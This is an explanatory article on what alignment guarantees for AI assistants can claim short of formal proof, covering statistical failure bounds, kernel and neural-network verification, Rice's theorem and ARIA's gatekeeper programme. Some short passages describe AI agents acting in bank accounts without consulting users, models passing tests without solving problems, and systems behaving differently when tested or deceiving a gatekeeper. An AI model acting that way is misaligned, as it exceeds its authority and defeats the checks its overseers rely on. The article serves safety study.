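# Alignment guarantees for AI systems without formal verification

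## What an alignment guarantee claims

An alignment guarantee is a stated claim, backed by evidence or argument, about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system will treat the interests of the person or organisation it acts for. Researchers call a system aligned when its behaviour matches what people want from it. Developers pursue alignment mostly through training, and a guarantee adds a claim that an outsider can check, with its conditions written down. Other branches of engineering have long worked with such claims. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) urges AI developers to do the same and gives bridges as an example. It reports that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

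The strictest guarantee is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification in every case covered by a model. Engineers have verified compilers and operating-system kernels this way, but nobody has a comparable proof for a general-purpose AI assistant. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that computational limits make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use unlikely. Anyone assessing these assistants therefore has to rely on weaker guarantees, whose value depends on exactly what they claim.

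### An assistant with access to email and payments

An AI assistant might read a user's email, send replies and pay bills from the user's bank account. Such an assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language one piece at a time. Engineers call it an "agent" because it carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Economists would call the user the "principal".

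People already use software of this kind. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that large US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customer accounts, and that some agents had attempted actions apparently independent of the user's instructions. Her sources were unnamed, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in most cases customers had handed over their passwords, against the banks' terms, and that the agents were largely doing as their users asked. In the modest exception described there, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. None of this coverage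 gives a rate for such behaviour.

Acting in the user's interests means more than obeying the last instruction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists five things to attend to. A request to pay the electricity bill roughly illustrates them. The immediate desire is to pay the supplier. The final goal is to keep the power on without going overdrawn. One background preference, which the user wouldn't think to mention, is that the money comes from the usual account. Respecting the user's autonomy means paying even if the assistant calculates that another supplier would be better, though it may point that out. Attending to wellbeing means considering the user's longer-term good, for example by noticing signs of distress about debt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026),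 which discusses that company's equivalent document, adds that an assistant should limit side effects by minimising irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the task and avoiding bad surprises.

Neither Claude's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution, and OpenAI describes the Model Spec partly as a target. Any trained system can depart from its intended behaviour, because training cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

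A guarantee also needs a specification, a precise statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. Any such statement leaves out much of a person's interests. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop saw a valid access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier, but could not see the instruction. The same purchase would have been fine under a different request, so the definition of authorisation has to refer to the task, and a list of permitted shops or a price limit is not enough. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider translate each request into explicit limits (search for 15 minutes, no purchase, no transfer of purchasing power to another agent) and that the user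 approve them before work starts.

For the payments assistant, a harmful deviation can be defined as any payment that the user did not authorise for the current task. This narrow definition leaves out a confidential email sent to the wrong person, an unpaid bill, and an authorised payment for something worthless. A broader specification, such as "the user never ends up worse off", is harder to apply because it concerns consequences and so requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the assistant's actions affect its surroundings.

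### The general form

Most of the guarantees in this field fit one sentence, or would if their authors filled in every part:

> Over *N* actions drawn from *D*, the probability of event *H* is at most *ε*, with confidence 1−*δ*, if assumptions *A* hold.

*H* is the event that the guarantee limits or rules out. Someone must be able to tell whether it has happened. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a "safety oracle", a rule that labels each output harmless (0) or harmful (1). The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any mistakes the oracle makes also affect the guarantee. For example, if reviewers of the assistant's payments cannot recognise a forged invoice, the bound covers only the unauthorised payments they can recognise.

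*D* is the operating distribution, meaning the range of situations the system encounters in use and how often it encounters each. For the assistant, it is a mix of utility bills, refunds, subscription renewals and attempted frauds. Nazeri and colleagues consider an extremely narrow *D*. They bound the probability of harmful output for one fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in how the model words its answer. In real use, *D* is wider and changes over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose test record might no longer apply if human drivers grew more aggressive around them. Similarly, fraudsters could start writing emails aimed at payment assistants once enough people use such assistants.

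*N* is the exposure, the number of actions the guarantee covers, and *ε* is the bound. Here *ε* limits the chance that *H* happens at least once in the *N* actions. Vendors may prefer to quote a rate per action, which sounds much smaller. If each payment independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one bad payment is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each payment has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, *p*, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 1,000 payments and about 63% over 10,000. These figures assume that the payments are independent. Even if they are not, the chance cannot exceed *p* times the number of payments, *N*. A per-payment rate of one in 100,000 is therefore enough to keep the chance at most 1% over 1,000 payments.

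The confidence level, 1−*δ*, is how often the procedure that produced the bound yields a correct one over repeated use. *A* contains everything else that must be true for the guarantee to hold. One common but risky assumption is that failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components, each failing at most once in *n* cases, fail together at most once in *n*² cases if their failures are independent. Suppose the assistant errs once in 1,000 payments and a separate checking program misses one error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an error goes undetected in one in a million payments. But an invoice forged well enough to fool the assistant may also fool the checker, and then the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

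With invented numbers, a guarantee for the assistant might read: "With 95% confidence, the probability that the assistant makes at least one payment the user did not authorise for the task is at most 1% over 1,000 payments drawn from the mix of requests that households made this spring. This holds if the mix of requests stays the same, the reviewers labelled the test payments correctly, the developer leaves the model unchanged, and the assistant behaves in use as it did under test."

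Writing the claim out this way makes it easier to dispute. A wrong payment of £3 counts the same as the loss of a user's savings, so a worried user might prefer an *H* restricted to payments above £100. A bank would look at the total, and if a million users make 1,000 payments each, the bound allows 10,000 people to suffer an unauthorised payment. A developer can also shrink *ε* by narrowing *H* or *D*, so the size of *ε* alone does not determine how strong a guarantee is.

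### Proofs, bounds, estimates and assurances

Claims with the same wording can have very different support. Dalrymple and colleagues count a proof, a sound upper bound or an estimate of an upper bound as a quantitative guarantee. Some guarantees in product marketing have no support.

- A proof establishes that *H* cannot happen in any case the model covers, so *ε* is zero and there is no *δ*. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof that a software layer around an AI model lets through no modelled event that breaks its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI produces.
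- A sound bound is a limit that the true value cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold; a statistical bound adds a known chance *δ* of error. A tester who samples the assistant's payments at random can compute one with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models.
- An estimate is a best guess, which the true value may exceed. Two unauthorised payments in 10,000 trials give an estimated rate of one in 5,000, and the real rate could easily be twice that.
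- An unsupported assurance names no event, bound or evidence. "Our assistant always puts you first" is one.

Estimates and bounds are easy to confuse. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. They give no confidence level, but one can calculate it. A car that fails at random, once per million miles on average, has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The test therefore supports its conclusion with only about 63% confidence, far below the 95% or 99% that statisticians usually ask for.

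A method can be sound even if some of its steps are unreliable. Besides the sampling method, Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. They steer the model towards harmful text, collect the harmful answers it produces, and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them in normal operation. The steering heuristic may work badly, but a bad search only makes the total smaller, and the total can never exceed the true probability of harm as the oracle defines it. This lower bound could refute a developer's claim that harm is rarer than some *ε*, but establishing that claim would require an upper bound.

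### Confidence and credence

A 95% confidence level means that if a tester repeated the test many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a correct bound on the assistant's true failure rate. That rate is a fixed, unknown number, but each repetition uses a different sample of payments and so may produce a different bound. The confidence level describes the procedure, not the chance that a particular bound is correct, since any single bound is either right or wrong.

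Credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It depends on both the test result and what the person had reason to believe beforehand, so it can differ greatly from the test's confidence level. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 assistants. Ten never make an unauthorised payment, and the other 990 fail slightly more often than the permitted rate. The test wrongly passes such an assistant 5% of the time, so it will certify all ten good assistants and about 50 bad ones. The procedure has performed as promised, with false certificates for about 5% of the assistants tested. But someone who knows these proportions and picks a certified assistant at random should have a credence of only about one in six that it meets the limit. If most assistants had been good to begin with, the same certificate would have justified a credence well above 95%.

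The assumptions in *A* widen the gap between the confidence level and a user's credence. The confidence level is calculated as if they were true, but a careful user has to consider how likely they are. If there is a serious chance that the assistant behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, more test payments of the same kind will tighten *ε* and *δ* without reducing that doubt. Credence has a weakness too, because two reasonable people who start from different beliefs can disagree about the same evidence. They can still use a confidence level to agree on what the test achieved.

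### Measuring, restricting and shaping incentives

Short of a full proof, there are broadly three ways to support a guarantee for the payments assistant.

One way to support an alignment guarantee is to measure the system's behaviour. A tester runs the system on a sample of tasks, counts the harmful deviations and computes a bound on how often they occur. The tester must be able to run the system but doesn't need to understand its inner workings. The guarantee then depends on the sample resembling real use.

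Another is to restrict what the assistant can do by design, so that it cannot cause some harms however the model behaves. Banks and officials already favour crude versions. CBS News reported that White House AI adviser David Sacks suggested to banks that they could give agents read-only access, which lets them view spending but not move money. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* recommends firm spending limits and the user's approval before every purchase. *Containment Verification* is the most rigorous version, with a proof about the enclosing software that holds regardless of the model's training or alignment. The proof does not cover effects outside the verified interface, including bugs in the operating system or hardware. Restrictions also do not prevent harm from the actions they permit. For example, a cap of £200 per payment does not stop the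 assistant from paying £150 to an approved plumber for work that never happened.

A developer can also shape the incentives behind the behaviour. Economists call a set of rules incentive compatible when an agent does best by reporting honestly and obeying, and they have studied such rules for managers, bidders and contractors. An AI system's incentives come largely from the scores it receives in training. If the developer rewards the assistant only for clearing bills quickly, paying a doubtful invoice scores better than stopping to ask. Penalising wrong payments more heavily than delays can make asking the better choice. The guarantee then depends on whether the trained system chooses the action that the scoring rule would reward most, including in situations that training never covered.

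## What formal verification can prove and where it stops

Testers can try only some of a program's inputs, but a proof can cover all of them because it works from the program's text. Suppose the payments assistant passes each request through a short program that refuses any amount above £200 and pays any other amount. If the amount is above £200, the program pays nothing. Otherwise, it pays the amount, which is at most £200. There are no other cases, so the program never makes a payment above £200 for any input.

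A proof about a program that repeats a step needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first repetition and stays true after each one. For a program that pays a list of bills, the invariant might be "the total paid so far is within the monthly limit". If the program pays a bill only when it fits within the remaining allowance, the invariant holds for a list of any length.

People make mistakes in long proofs, so engineers write them in a formal language, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be a few hundred lines of code. Anyone who trusts that code can accept a proof from an untrusted author, including an AI system.

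### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls a computer's memory and which resources each program may use, so a bug in it can undermine everything that runs on top. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof covering about 8,700 lines of seL4's C code.

The correctness proof for the seL4 operating system kernel starts from an abstract specification, which describes what the kernel should do in response to each request from a program. It shows that the specification allows everything the C code can do. This relation, called refinement, rules out crashes and many familiar security holes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. It also lets engineers prove further properties about the short specification and carry them over to the code. Later work used this to show that seL4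 stops one program from reading or altering another's memory without permission.

The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and the whole effort took roughly 20 person-years. The 2009 version assumed that the hardware, the compiler that translates C into machine instructions, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were correct. Hardware is a weak point. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

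A verified kernel could keep an AI assistant's language model away from the user's stored bank password, so every payment would have to go through a separate payment program. The kernel's proof would not show that the user wants those payments.

### What verifiers prove about neural networks

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, set by training. Its code is short, but it may have hundreds of billions of weights, so a person has no readable cases to reason through. Researchers have instead built automatic verifiers, mostly for much smaller networks.

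Neural network verifiers most often check robustness. Given an input *x* and a small distance *r*, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every input whose values each lie within *r* of the corresponding values in *x*. For a network that reads photographed invoices, this could mean proving that no slight change to the pixels makes it read £80 as £800.

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once a verifier fixes which units pass their numbers on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. But *n* units have up to 2^*n* on–off patterns. Exact verifiers such as Reluplex search these patterns cleverly but still take exponential time in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved in 2017 that this verification problem is NP-complete, which means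 nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Faster verifiers start with the range of possible inputs, compute a range for each unit in turn, and end with a range that must contain the output. The method is sound, but the final range can be wider than necessary. Suppose the input lies between 0 and 1, two units both copy it, and the network outputs their difference. The true output is always 0, but the verifier treats the two units as independent, so it reports a range from −1 to 1 and cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5.

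Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, ran this kind of verifier on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to check that its output was at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The verifier certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For the full region, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. This mostly shows how loose the verifier's ranges are, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of a general impossibility result. Each of the 32 units switches along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact verifier could check every piece almost instantly.

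Verifiers can handle much larger networks than they used to. In 2017 Reluplex handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. α,β-CROWN, which repeatedly won the field's annual competition in the 2020s, can handle image networks with millions of weights. The largest language models are still several orders of magnitude larger. They also use a different architecture, the transformer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 proof that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is harder in the worst case than checking ReLU networks.

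Another difficulty, besides scale, is that a robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one input, and somebody has to decide that every input in that neighbourhood should get the same answer. This is usually reasonable for images but often isn't for text, since deleting the word "not" from an email is a tiny change that should change what the assistant does.

### World model, specification and verifier

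Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof from the network's outputs to their effects on the world. They call the approach "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. (They rank verifiers on an eleven-level scale, from no quantitative guarantee up to a proof that people can read.)

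The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. In one of their examples, an AI system screens requests to manufacture DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. For the payments assistant, the specification might be "the account never goes overdrawn", and the world model would cover the balance, upcoming bills and the bank's processing times. The verifier would approve a proposed payment only after proving it could not lead to an overdraft.

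Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong. If any appeared, a trusted backup would take over, because switching off some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, would be dangerous.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to develop this idea, with David Dalrymple as its first director. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

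ARIA has since moved £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof. It had set the money aside for a dedicated team to build specialised AI for the programme, but Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that such a team seemed much less valuable because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its tooling work is fully funded, and its applications now start with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

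These goals are more achievable, but they are also different. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a demonstration, would protect a power grid from attackers, including AI systems, but it would not show that an AI assistant serves its user.

### No specification of the user's interests

A proof needs a specification in mathematical language. Engineers routinely write these for many machines, such as a requirement that a robot arm never enter a certain region. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder for a general assistant, and they consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of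 a neural network.

One response is to specify something measurable that usually goes along with the user's interests. But a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure without serving those interests. If the specification says that no bill may be paid late, the assistant could comply by paying every invoice on arrival, including fraudulent ones. Learning the specification from the user's behaviour has a related problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several different accounts of what a person wants.

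People's preferences can also change after a specification is written. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that AI systems may change the preferences by which people later judge them. A user who has relied on the assistant for a year might no longer mind that it switches suppliers without asking. A proof based on last year's specification would still hold, but that specification might no longer match what the user wants.

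In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a peer-reviewed AAAI 2026 paper, Aran Nayebi models alignment as a conversation in which several agents, human and artificial, must approximately agree about several objectives. He proves a lower bound on how much they must communicate in the worst case. The bound grows with the number of agents and objectives, and it holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode "all human values" and that developers should choose a smaller set of objectives. The bound is much less of an obstacle for a system serving one user with a few priorities about bills than for one meant to satisfy everybody.

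### No accurate world model

A proof about the world is only as reliable as the world model it uses, and small errors in the model add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%, and even that error rate would need supporting evidence.

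Human behaviour is especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. This works, but the system must then always prepare for the worst case, however unlikely. Suppose the user might spend up to the card's limit at any moment. The verifier can then guarantee no overdraft only if the assistant always keeps that much in the account, so in a month when money is short, the assistant would leave the electricity bill unpaid.

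Sceptics of the whole approach argue that proofs apply to symbols, while physics, biology and society don't come with complete sets of rules. Engineers used formal methods to check onboard software for the Perseverance rover, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. In 2022 researchers simulated about 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterial cell. Proving that a new DNA sequence could never hurt anyone would seem to require simulating human bodies for years, starting from measurements that nobody can take. Sceptics also doubt that AI will solve these modelling problems before the dangers arrive. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer couldn't tell from the proof alone whether the physical machine matches the one it describes.

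Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a system could succeed by trial and error, just as a burglar can get into a house by trying one window after another without a model that would let anyone prove which window will open.

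The better reply is that the most useful proofs may be narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. If the synthesiser's specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof doesn't require simulating a human body. This answers the objection about simulation but gives up the broader claim, since the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The sceptics' question about matching the proof to the machine also remains, and Ammann treats it as an open problem for ARIA's programme.

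### Rice's theorem

Some limits would remain even with a perfect specification and world model. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It states that if a property of programs' behaviour is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has that property.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a perfect checker for the property "never pays a stranger". Take any program *M* and write a new program that runs *M* without making any payments and then, if *M* stops, pays a stranger. The new program is safe exactly when *M* never stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

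The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. The seL4 team needed to verify only one kernel, and they designed it with the proof in mind. Some individual programs are still hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and misbehaves only if it finds one. Proving this program safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do since 1742. But a payments assistant doesn't need to contain such a program, and a cautious checker can reject any program it can't verify.

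Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also accepts that a fixed system can be verified at a given moment. For systems that rewrite themselves, he uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This too is a claim about all systems at once, so a developer could still build a particular system that installs an update only if it comes with a checked proof that the property will hold. That system would reject some good updates.

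Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and finite numerical precision, as Agarwal acknowledges. Someone could in principle check such a model by trying every input, but a model that distinguishes 100,000 word fragments has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments each, so this would take too much computation. The problem becomes undecidable again when the assistant can write and run its own programs.

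### The certification trilemma

Agarwal combines several of these limits, arguing that no checker for alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once when alignment means correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one never rejects an aligned system. A checker is tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

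She gives two reasons, which she calls barriers. The "semantic" barrier is that a sound and complete checker would have to solve a problem that is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. The "statistical" barrier is that a tractable checker can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may behave identically on all of them.

A toy example illustrates the statistical barrier. A system with a single weight *θ* takes inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 for inputs above *θ* and 0 for the rest. It counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Systems with *θ* = 0.04 and *θ* = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a checker that tries none of those inputs cannot distinguish the systems. Agarwal shows that *n* trials always leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary of alignment falls in the middle of that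 gap, a sound checker must reject all the aligned systems in a range at least half as wide as the gap.

Her proof assumes that the checker can only try inputs. A checker that reads *θ* would settle the toy case with one comparison. The verifiers described above all read the network's weights, so the statistical barrier, as proved, doesn't apply to them. Agarwal's claim that each barrier would survive without the other fails for the same reason. If NP-complete problems had fast solutions, a checker that reads the weights could quickly verify many properties of ReLU networks. Assuming that no such solutions exist, the trilemma still holds for these checkers because of the computational barrier. Agarwal is an independent researcher, and her paper and those of Pérez-Acle and Gumbau Mezquita are preprints with no stated peer review.

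Agarwal also describes three options that remain. Developers who give up guaranteed speed can verify small networks exactly, as Reluplex does. They can give up completeness and certify behaviour over a limited range of inputs. Or they can rely on statistical tests and accept a small chance of certifying a bad system. The payments assistant's developers might verify a small fraud detector exactly and test the language model statistically.

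### Rulebooks for programs that an AI writes

Pérez-Acle studies an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from each program's code whether to let it run. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and it can approve a program only with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He assumes the programs can perform any computation and might run forever.

Under these assumptions, violations of a rule that begins with "never" can be proved, but compliance cannot always be. If a program pays a stranger, a record of the payment proves the violation. But no rulebook lets the gatekeeper approve every program that never pays a stranger without also approving some that do. The proof uses the same construction as the argument for Rice's theorem above. For two other rules, "the output never depends on a secret" and "every request eventually gets an answer", the gatekeeper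 cannot reliably confirm either compliance or violation.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and pays a stranger if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe because it never pays anyone. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

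Real computers impose time limits, which make the question decidable. The gatekeeper can run the program in a sealed environment until the time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can do little better than this in the worst case, because a program can consult the checker about itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running each for 128 steps missed none. The programs were uniformly random instructions for a simple imaginary computer, so the results are weak evidence about code from a language model, and even weaker evidence about code from a model trying to deceive its gatekeeper.

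However, a gatekeeper only needs to approve the safe programs the user requires and reject all unsafe ones. It can approve or reject any other safe program. Linux already works this way when it loads small extension programs known as eBPF programs. It accepts those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. The payments assistant could likewise be limited to a few simple kinds of program for sorting bills. Alternatively, the gatekeeper could let any program run and check each payment when the program attempts it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the gatekeeper no longer has to predict what the program will do.

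### Proofs written by AI

Little software has a proof like seL4's because such proofs take so much work. AI systems could change that, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. If the checker works, a false step in a proof wastes computing time but cannot lead the checker to accept a false theorem. Dalrymple told ARIA that this checking also makes proof a good training task. Models can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

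How much labour this saves on large systems is still uncertain. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, work that would take human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. That is nearly twice as much code as seL4's proof covered, but the model didn't have to prove its code correct. Ammann thinks the ability to verify software has not kept pace with the ability to write it. ARIA's 2026 funding call treats the size of system that AI can now help verify as an open question. The savings could be large, especially for software written with proof in mind, but there is no well-documented AI equivalent to compare with the 20 person-years spent on seL4.

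Even if proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof becomes automatic, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people write and inspect them. AI can help with this too, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications differ. But no checker can confirm that a specification matches what the user had in mind. An AI system might prove in seconds that the payments assistant pays only invoices found in the user's inbox, but that proof would still hold if the assistant paid a forged invoice that had arrived there.

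## Bounding the failure rate by testing

Someone who cannot prove that the payments assistant behaves well can still run it many times and count its mistakes. Even if it makes none, the test supports an upper limit on how often it fails.

### The limit from a clean run

Suppose each test payment goes wrong with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* payments go right is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, for example, the assistant would get through 300 payments without a mistake only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees a clean run looks for the failure rate at which such a run would have had a probability of exactly *δ*. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = *δ* gives the upper limit:

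*p* = 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*).

If the true failure rate is above this limit, the probability of a clean run is less than *δ*. The probability that the tester reports too low a limit is therefore also less than *δ*, as a confidence level of 1 − *δ* requires.

At 95% confidence, the limit is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to public sets of prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 such prompts, the limit on its harm rate is 0.57%.

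Ten thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3 in 10,000. The tester sets this limit at the rate where 10,000 payments in a row would go right only 5% of the time. At that rate, the next 10,000 payments would therefore have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The limit is the highest rate that the test did not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

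| Clean trials | 95% limit on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next 10,000 actions, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1% |

By the same algebra, to show that the chance of any failure over *N* actions is below *ε*, the tester needs *N* × ln *δ* / ln(1 − *ε*) clean trials. With *ε* at 1% and 95% confidence, that is 298 test payments for every payment covered. The guarantee sketched earlier for the assistant, at most a 1% chance of an unauthorised payment over 1,000 payments, would take about 298,000 clean trials.

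Small tests can still detect common failures. According to Kaur, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of giving none across 520 prompts, but a model that does so one time in 1,000 has a 59% chance. Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should shift someone's beliefs. If a person thinks the harm rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, with equal probability, 520 clean prompts should lower their credence in the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

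### When some trials fail

After *x* failures in *n* trials, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which *x* or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly *δ*:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) = *δ*, summing over *k* from 0 to *x*.

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* failures, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to place them among *n* trials. If *x* is zero, only the first term remains and the equation reduces to the one for a clean run. Otherwise a computer has to solve it.

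This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The two-sided form uses *δ*/2 for the upper limit and adds a lower limit, the failure rate at which *x* or more failures would have probability *δ*/2. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided form, so at 95% confidence their upper limit after a run with no failures is about 3.7/*n*.

One failure in 10,000 trials raises the one-sided limit from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10,000, and two failures raise it to 6.3. With two failures, the two-sided interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 in 10,000, so the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest.

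The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. Otherwise, a developer could rerun a failed test with fresh payments until a bad system passes. A system only slightly worse than the limit has nearly a 5% chance of passing each time, and about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

### Very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. They often require that an airliner's critical systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this demand is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

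Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

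Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using degrees of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system, then watches it run for some period without failing, should give it an even chance of lasting that long again. To give it an even chance of running a billion more hours without failure, the observer must therefore watch it for a billion hours. Other evidence can shorten the test only if it is already very strong. In one of their examples, an observer who tests a system for only 1,000 hours can give it an even chance of lasting a million hours only by believing roughly that before the test begins.

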